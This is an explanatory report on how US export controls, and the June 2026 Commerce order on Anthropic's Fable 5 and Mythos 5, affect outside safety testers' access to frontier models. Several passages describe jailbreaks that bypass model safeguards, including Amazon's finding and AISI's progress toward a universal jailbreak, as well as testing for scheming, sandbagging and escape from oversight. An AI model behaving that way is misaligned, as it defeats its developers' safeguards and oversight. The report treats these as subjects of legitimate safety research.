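# Independent Safety Researchers' Access to Frontier AI Models under Export Controls

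## Outside safety testing and the basics of US export controls

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, and most of the leading developers are American. These companies test their own models before release. Outside testers also examine the models to find out whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether they deceive their users, and whether a determined user can get around their safeguards. Developers cite the results in their risk assessments, and governments want them because companies have an incentive to judge their own models favorably.

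The US government uses export controls to decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to which countries and people. These controls affect AI testing because many outside testers are not US citizens or do not work in the United States, and because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Aerospace firms, chipmakers and research universities have worked under that rule for decades. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from two new models made by the AI company.

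### Who tests from outside

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can finish on its own, and studies whether such a system could escape human oversight. Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from their developers. Security companies such as Irregular sell testing that measures a model's hacking skill or looks for jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get past its safeguards. University groups tend to work on the methods themselves, for example by studying why a safeguard fails or whether a model's internal activity reveals something that its answers do not.

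Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concentrate on dangers to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The European Union's AI Office may also evaluate models, and may bring in independent experts to do so.

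*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from RUSI, a London defense and security think tank, distinguishes these evaluators from cybersecurity staff, who want the same restricted models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A bank's security team may need a strong model but have no interest in whether it schemes. An access program built for the bank can therefore leave the evaluators out.

### How deep the access goes

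What testers can learn about a model, such as whether it can break into a common type of web server, depends on what the company lets them do.

With ordinary API access, the tester sends requests over the internet while the model stays on the company's machines. If the tester asks for an attack on a practice server and the model refuses, the refusal shows little more than that the safeguards stopped that request in that wording.

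The company can instead offer API access with the safeguards removed. It supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and switches off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. The tester can then see how far the model gets when it attempts the attack.

A tester can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it some more, perhaps on a few hundred solved hacking exercises. The tester then repeats the test. If the score jumps, the skill was easier to bring out than the first attempt suggested, and a criminal who got hold of the model could do the same.

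Testers inspect a model's internal activity by reading the numbers that pass through it as it works. If the model fails the exercise, they can look for signs that it recognized the test and failed on purpose.

The last kind of access is a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help, and could, for example, repeat last year's test on a version the company has since withdrawn.

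*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these arrangements into three bands. Black-box access means sending the model prompts and reading its answers, with or without safeguards. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including fine-tuning. A company can give white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights by keeping them on its own servers and letting the tester work through a special interface. Under export law, whether the tester receives a copy can matter more than anything the tester does with the model.

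If a shallow test finds no dangerous capability, the model may lack one, or something may have hidden it. Deeper access lets testers remove whatever might be hiding a capability, which reduces what Charnock and colleagues call false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that exist but go undetected.

Outside evaluators often get black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who learns how to defeat the classifiers holds information that an attacker would pay for, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to commit crimes. Charnock and colleagues think that technical limits, contracts and precautions from other industries can probably contain these risks. RUSI expects demand for access to keep growing as models become more sophisticated.

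### The export rules in outline

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting things that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A reader who knows four terms from the EAR can understand much of how the rules work.

An *item* is anything the rules can cover: a physical good, software, or "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint is technology, and so is an engineer's spoken explanation of it.

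An *export* usually means sending an item out of the country. But if a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the EAR treat that as an export to the person's own country, called a deemed export. A conversation can be enough for a release, though the legal test for "release" is more demanding than the everyday word suggests.

A *license* is permission from BIS for a particular export. Most items can be exported to most destinations without one. Items that do need a license usually appear on a control list, where each has an entry with a code (an ECCN) and a statement of which exports require one.

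A *foreign person* is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. Any organization not formed under US law is also a foreign person, including AISI, regardless of its staff's citizenship. Birthplace alone does not determine an individual's status, so a researcher born in Shanghai who has become a US citizen is not a foreign person.

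Whether a given tester may use a given model then comes down to four questions.

1. Do the EAR control the model? BIS can add a kind of model to the control list by publishing a rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recalls that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule briefly did this for model weights, before President Trump rescinded it. BIS can also send one company an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and with no published rule.
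2. Does the access count as an export? Sending the weights to a laboratory in London plainly does. Typing questions in London to a model that runs in Virginia is much less clear. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software over the internet, as Rozenshtein points out, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to it.
3. Does an exclusion apply? The one that matters most to academics is the fundamental research exclusion, which leaves uncontrolled the technology that arises from research meant for open publication. It protects what the research produces. Whether it does anything for the restricted model that a researcher starts from is a harder matter.
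4. Is there a permission? It may be a license exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets stated conditions, or an individual license that someone has to apply for.

A tester needs permission from BIS only if the model is controlled, the access counts as an export, and no exclusion applies. Most ideas for preserving outside testing aim either to avoid meeting one of these conditions or to provide the permission. Structured access, in which outsiders study a model under technical and contractual limits without receiving it, is meant to keep the test from becoming an export. Testing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, relies on the law's lenient treatment of published material. A special exception for safety research, or an agreement with an allied government, would provide permission.

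Export controls can apply to a model's answers separately from the model. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that some outputs of frontier models are controlled technology even when the model is not, so a test of chemical or biological weapons knowledge could release controlled information to whoever runs it. Safety testers are unusually exposed to this risk because drawing out dangerous answers is a large part of their job.

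### How many researchers are foreign persons

Deemed exports matter here because many people in the field are not US citizens. The best figures concern doctoral students, who do much of the work in university groups. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments in the United States and Canada that grant computing doctorates, counted 16,989 computer science doctoral students, of whom 9,714 were nonresident, 4,930 were resident and 2,345 were of unknown status. Nonresidents made up 57 percent of the total and 66 percent of those whose status the departments knew. They will probably remain common in the near future, as 77 percent of applicants to computing doctoral programs were international.

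These are computer science students in general, about 8 percent of them at Canadian universities, though AI and machine learning are the largest specialty among new doctorates. The share is similar in US-only data. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences master's and doctoral student demographics*, citizens and permanent residents made up 38.3 percent of US doctoral students in the field in 2023, leaving about 62 percent who were neither. That group is close to the legal category, except for the few who are refugees or have similar protection.

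Even at the lowest of these figures, 57 percent, a professor who picked three doctoral students at random would pick no foreign persons only about 8 percent of the time (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43).

The share also exceeds half at the doctoral and postdoctoral levels. Nonresidents earned 50.4 percent of the computer science doctorates that the Computing Research Association counted for 2025, and 64 percent of those for which departments knew the student's residency status. Temporary visa holders held 58.3 percent of US postdoctoral posts in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*. That figure covers all of science, engineering and health, so it doesn't measure the share in AI.

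The evidence for company laboratories is thinner because the companies do not publish the numbers. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it opened its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, seven of them born in China. Neither figure accounts for legal status. Some of these researchers will have become US citizens or permanent residents, whom the EAR treat the same as people born in the United States.

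The country a researcher comes from also matters because license requirements and exceptions differ by country. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) sampled more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute figure of 38 percent for 2022, so the share is now probably a little over 40 percent. A Chinese degree is only a rough guide to Chinese citizenship. The Carnegie Endowment also found that just 34 percent of the sampled researchers worked in the United States, down from 46 percent in 2022. For testers among the other two-thirds, the issue is ordinary export across a border.

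### A team of ten

Suppose BIS requires a license to send a certain model's weights to any foreign country or foreign person. The developer offers a ten-person American nonprofit a copy for one week of testing.

| Members | Status and location | What giving them the weights would be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | US citizens in the US, one born in China | No export |
| 1 | Indian citizen with a green card, in the US | No export |
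| 1 | Iranian citizen with refugee status, in the US | No export |
| 2 | Chinese citizens on student visas, in the US | Deemed exports to China |
| 1 | French citizen on a work visa, in the US | Deemed export to France |
| 1 | British citizen on a work visa, in the US | Deemed export to the UK |
| 1 | US citizen working from London | Ordinary export to the UK |

Five people can start on Monday. An exclusion is unlikely to help the rest, because the developer has no plan to publish these weights. The French and British members might qualify for a license exception, since existing ones let nationals of partner countries receive certain controlled technology, according to Just Security. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, who need individual licenses. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the nonprofit has to keep the applicant away from the controlled work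 while BIS decides. The team has only a week to test, so the decision would very likely come too late. The five also can't simply brief their colleagues each evening, because a detailed enough account of controlled technology is itself a release.

Suppose the developer keeps the weights and gives the team API access. On Rozenshtein's reading, a control on the weights would not apply to ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers. All ten team members could then work, including the American in London. If the government instead bars foreign persons from any use of the model, as it did in June 2026, the two Chinese students and their French and British colleagues cannot use it even through the API.

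## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Glasswing partners had received an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and some organizations kept access to it throughout the events of June.

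### From release to shutdown and back

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Their source close to Anthropic said the demand came without warning. But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to get the company to pull the model.

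Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get an individual license before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any foreign person, including through deemed exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces that passage. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the document was legally an is-informed letter.

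By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for every customer, though its other models stayed available. The license requirement did not cover Americans using the models in the United States, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said he thinks the government wanted to block Americans too and used export controls as the legal tool. If so, Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality. A company with working checks could have kept its American customers and testers and cut off only foreign ones.

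Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, lifting the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list held more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained controlled, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

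| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Listed US organizations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | Listed US organizations, with others to follow |

Mythos 5 came back more slowly than Fable 5. On June 30, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on restoring it to the remaining partners, including the foreign ones. The end of the license requirement therefore did not guarantee that foreign testers who needed the less restricted model would get it back. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and harmful to global AI safety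 and governance.

### How serious the flaw was

The government had still not publicly explained its concern by June 24, when a customer's lawsuit brought the order back into the news. Its account comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic had itself judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if users can easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the public has something close to the model Anthropic held back, which is a reason to take the government's worry seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have come if the company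 had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic and the government were already in conflict before Amazon's report. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may have triggered an order that part of the government already wanted.

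Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic responded by trying the same tasks on other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

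Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and chose its own reviewer. Still, the claim is specific enough for others to check, and about 100 security professionals endorsed a similar one. It is good evidence that this finding gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether the safeguards would stop the next attempt, which might reach skills that only Mythos-class models have.

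Britain's AISI had more worrying evidence on that point. On June 9 Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, as quoted by The Stack. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior instead of one narrow task. Three days later Anthropic wrote that no tester had found one, which is compatible with Davies's report of progress. The Stack could not establish whether AISI's work had influenced the order. If it had not, the government acted on what looks like the less serious of the two findings.

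Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Moussouris, quoted in Fortune (Kahn 2026), had predicted that no one could meaningfully fix the flaw and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right that the attempt would make the model somewhat worse for defenders.

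Anthropic also reports that CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, testers inside the Commerce Department rated highly the safeguards whose failure had prompted the department's order. CAISI's own report would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary, but according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

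### What happened to the testers

AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, along with the US government and several private organizations. It was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Stack that the ban oddly prevented AISI from helping Anthropic fix the kind of weakness that worried the US government.

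The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. AISI's blog posts of June 8, 18 and 30 concern other subjects, and there is no public record of which tests it had to abandon. Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 in September, after the controls had ended, without letting AISI test it first.

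Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to join Glasswing. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get the model. Some reports list it among the organizations that the order cut off, but the more detailed accounts say it had been invited and did not yet have access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September. The order contributed to the delay, as did, according to Techzine, months of wrangling over the nature and scope of the access. Because ENISA's access is for defensive use, its case shows more about how the order affected a foreign public body than about how it affected safety evaluation.

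The shutdown also affected private testers. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that it cut short testing of Fable 5 by 0DIN, which tests models for jailbreaks. *Progress Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the same period, mentions no loss of access. It describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier project in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR may have had no work under way on the two new models, or it may have left the matter out. If the project inside Anthropic had taken place in mid-June and relied on the new models, a researcher who was a foreign person would have had to stop using them.

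There is no comparable record of the order interrupting a named university project. Few such projects can have got far, because the public had Fable 5 for only three days. Academics could continue with Opus 4.8, but that didn't help those studying the strongest model. Fable 5 was also hard to measure while it was online, because its safeguards passed some requests to Opus 4.8, so testers could end up scoring the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time. Anthropic did so during the shutdown, so a safeguard test from June 10 and one from July 2 examined different systems.

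About 200 organizations, including the US government, had received Mythos Preview, and some kept it throughout. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, both American companies that use the model to protect systems, confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic had begun moving its Glasswing partners to Mythos 5 on June 9. It did not explain how it decided who would keep the older model. No public record shows whether AISI or any independent evaluator kept it.

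The order also applied to safety staff inside Anthropic. For two weeks, its foreign employees needed a license to use Mythos 5, and the same restriction on Fable 5 lasted all 18 days. Axios reported that the effects were immediate because many foreign-born workers there need the models for their jobs. Some of the repair work took place during this period, when a foreign engineer helping to build the new classifier could not legally have tested it on Fable 5 without a license. Anthropic has not published how many people lost access or which projects stopped.

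### The incentives for reporting a flaw

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and give it time to fix the problem before the public hears about it. Amazon followed the first step by telling Anthropic, but this led to everyone losing access to the model, including Amazon. An engineer there told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about the company having "snitched", while others regretted never having had a chance to use Fable 5.

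A tester abroad has more to lose than Amazon did. If a serious finding can lead to an order against foreign persons, a tester who reports one, rather than something trivial, risks losing access to the model and being unable to check the repair. Each outside test may also produce a document that someone can take to the White House, so a cautious developer might invite fewer testers or bind them to stricter secrecy. A company with a competing model to sell could also gain from raising the alarm. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon, which it did not name, called senior officials before the shutdown, though this is not evidence that they acted in bad faith.

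If the order punished Anthropic for dismissing a warning, as the government says, the incentives look better, because developers will take the next researcher's report more seriously. Many safety researchers would welcome that. But this only works if developers know in advance how serious a flaw must be to prompt an order and how long they have to respond. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that this decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A 90-minute deadline is also very short for a repair that involves training a new classifier.

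The treatment of Moussouris may also discourage experts from giving companies a second opinion. According to an Axios report that Kahn cites, an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of reviewer had worsened the dispute because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". An expert who wants to keep working with the government might decline a similar request.

Anthropic has since tried to make the consequences of a report more predictable. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's tests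 are right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored at or near the bottom. Researchers can also submit jailbreaks through a new program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

But the scale is a proposal by companies and does not bind the government. Anthropic has also promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, so a researcher who reports one should assume that the government will hear of it. It is unknown whether anyone has withheld findings as a result. 0DIN, at least, published its findings on June 16, during the shutdown.

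### The open letter and the Legion lawsuit

On Sunday, June 14, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. More than 100 people eventually signed the group's letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. They wrote that the purpose of research like Amazon's was continuous improvement, "not to ban the technology".

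The signatories disagreed on whether the government should regulate AI models. They wanted any rules to rest on scientific evaluations, developed with input from industry and academia, and to come out of a democratic rule-making process. They also asked for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems, and for no more regulation than public safety requires. Most of the signatories work in corporate security, and a few are academics. They were asking mainly for access to a defensive tool, so their letter is weaker evidence of what safety evaluators need. But giving companies time to fix a flaw would help evaluators as much as anyone, because a tester could report a problem without setting off an immediate shutdown.

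Members of Congress asked for an explanation on June 18. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they called the order a significant new use of export control powers. They had to rely on public accounts and outside experts to understand its legal form.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, asking the court to cancel the order. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said that it would also seek a temporary block on enforcement while the case went on.

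A week later the controls were no longer in effect, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Because the suit ended early, no court ruled on whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order.

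## How a model becomes subject to a license requirement

BIS has tried both routes to control AI models. It published a control list entry that applied to every developer whose model fit the description, but never enforced it. It also sent an is-informed letter to a single developer.

### The list entry for model weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the first entry for model weights. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow* that the entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations, counting initial and later training together. Sending such weights to any country required a license unless an exception applied.

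The EAR do not cover published technology, so the entry left out open-weight models. It also left out closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. If the most advanced open-weight model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have needed no license, even though it was over the nominal limit.

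Further training could make an open-weight model's weights controlled, but only if it exceeded a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or 25 percent of the most advanced open-weight model's total, whichever was higher. In the same example, that limit is 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A tester who fine-tunes an open model on a few hundred solved exercises uses a tiny fraction of that.

For closed weights above the threshold, a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) covered organizations headquartered in the United States or in a group of allies and partners. The group, which the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg puts at 18, included the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The exception did not allow exports to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS also planned strict security conditions for weights stored abroad.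 AISI would probably have qualified for the exception.

Accounts differ on how BIS would have judged applications from everyone else. ArentFox Schiff describes a presumption of approval for allied countries and of denial elsewhere, while Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports a presumption of denial for every application. The difference matters little for most allied testers, who could have used the exception instead of applying. An evaluator headquartered in India or Brazil could have expected a refusal under either account.

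The rule was fairly permissive about deemed exports. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country needed no license to release the weights to their "permanent regular employees" of any nationality, so a Chinese engineer employed by an American developer could have worked with them. The exemption suited company laboratories better than universities, because a doctoral student or visiting researcher does not obviously count as a permanent regular employee.

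In the earlier example of the ten-person American nonprofit, only five people could start work without a license. Under 4E091, eight probably could have. The French and British staff would have been covered as employees, and the American in London through the AIA exception. The two Chinese students would still have needed a license, unless BIS accepted them as permanent regular employees.

### What became of 4E091

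On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS also promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it at a later date.

The entry then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the May 2025 announcement as the rescission and concludes that Commerce was unlikely to have a list entry available in June 2026. That is right in practice, though 4E091 was formally still in the regulations. The administration had disowned the entry and would have found it awkward to revive. The entry also covered only weights, while the government wanted to stop people from using the models.

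BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals mainly with chips and foreign data centers. BIS wrote there that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the removed provisions include 4E091 and several license exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing, as well as the worldwide reach of one rule on foreign-made chips, but neither concerns weights. The announced changes include no new control on models. The public can comment on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

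### The is-informed letter

BIS can send an is-informed letter confidentially. The public could read the June letter because Bloomberg published it on June 16. A tester who loses access because of a confidential letter may have only the developer's account of what the government required.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter appeared to treat a whole model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. If so, this was the first time Commerce had done that. Technology in the legal sense has to serve some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and was not written with today's AI systems in mind.

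Commerce cited two legal grounds for the order, a power over emerging technology in the Export Control Reform Act and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The order as written is justified only if at least one of them supports a license requirement for every country and every foreign person.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which describes an is-informed letter almost exactly.

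The section also gives the government a decent argument that a control can apply worldwide. The Secretary must at least require licenses for embargoed countries, and the section sets no outer limit on where a control may apply. In choosing the level of control, the Secretary must consider the existing lists of restricted countries and the technology's likely uses and users. The government could argue that Commerce did so and decided that a model anyone can reach over the internet needs a worldwide rule.

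The power covers only technology that has first been "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several departments to weigh how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States. It also requires a period for public notice and comment. No public record shows that the government put Mythos-class models through this process.

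The history doesn't help Commerce much either. In November 2018, the department invited comments on which technologies count as emerging (MassPoint, 2018), and in August 2020 it asked about foundational ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a later report by a congressional commission that criticized the department for not following through. Commerce could argue that the 2018 request supplied the required comment period, but that request asked the public what belongs in a category, which is different from deciding that a particular technology does.

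Another possible defense, that the Act elsewhere exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedure, looks weak. BIS routinely relies on that exemption to issue final rules without prior notice and comment, as in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). But Congress wrote a comment period into the process that the interim power depends on, and courts often let a specific requirement prevail over a general exemption.

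Citing section 4817 also brought in a limit on controlling information. US sanctions law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and section 4817(b)(4) forbids Commerce to use its section 4817 power on anything that the sanctions provision protects. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit argued that Anthropic's models and their answers were informational materials. No court has decided the point, but the argument has a firmer basis against a license requirement that rests on section 4817 than the essay suggests.

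### Military intelligence in named countries

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (15 CFR 744.22), the regulation that Commerce cited, requires no process for identifying a technology. It lets BIS inform a company that "specific exports" of any item under the EAR need a license, but only if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will be used for, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and several countries under heavy US restrictions, including Iran and North Korea.

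The best argument for a worldwide license requirement is the risk of diversion. An export to a country the regulation does not name, such as Germany, can require a license if the goods may end up with Russian military intelligence, and the regulation covers such organizations "wherever located". A hostile intelligence service could open an account through a front company in almost any country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave a factual basis to the fear that foreign military intelligence would obtain them.

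But a risk that some customers are fronts does not show that every customer is a risk. The order covered AISI, a Canadian programmer and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California, and nothing public suggests that Commerce found a danger of diversion for any of them. "Specific exports" is hard to read as all exports to everyone. Two weeks later Commerce exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organizations from the requirement on Mythos 5, which suggests that it had not needed to cover them all. Mayer Brown calls using these grounds for a requirement that covers every foreign person "without precedent".

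The regulation defines a military-intelligence end use as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items, or incorporating something into them, in support of an armed service's intelligence organization. Using a model to break into a company's network may or may not meet that definition, and Commerce did not explain in the letter which end use it had in mind.

The ground BIS chooses for requiring a license also affects a tester's chances of getting one. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the only license exception is for official use by the US government, which CAISI could rely on but AISI could not. The section was written to keep technology from Russian military intelligence, so it is poorly suited to judging a British safety test.

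Neither ground easily supports the whole order. Section 4817 can plausibly apply worldwide, but only to technology that the government has properly identified. Section 744.22 does not require that identification, but it does require a link to particular military users. Commerce cannot easily use one power to make up for the limits of the other, because each has its own conditions. The Act's broad general powers over exports might support the order better, but Mayer Brown does not list them among the grounds in the letter.

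### The 0Y521 holding category

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items that need control but have no entry yet. The "Y" stands for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. BIS would first decide which technical features make a model a concern and then publish them, so that all developers would know which models were covered.

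BIS created the category in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012). Before BIS can add an item, the Defense and State Departments must agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. Advisory committees with industry members review a draft. The control takes effect only when BIS publishes a final rule describing the item.

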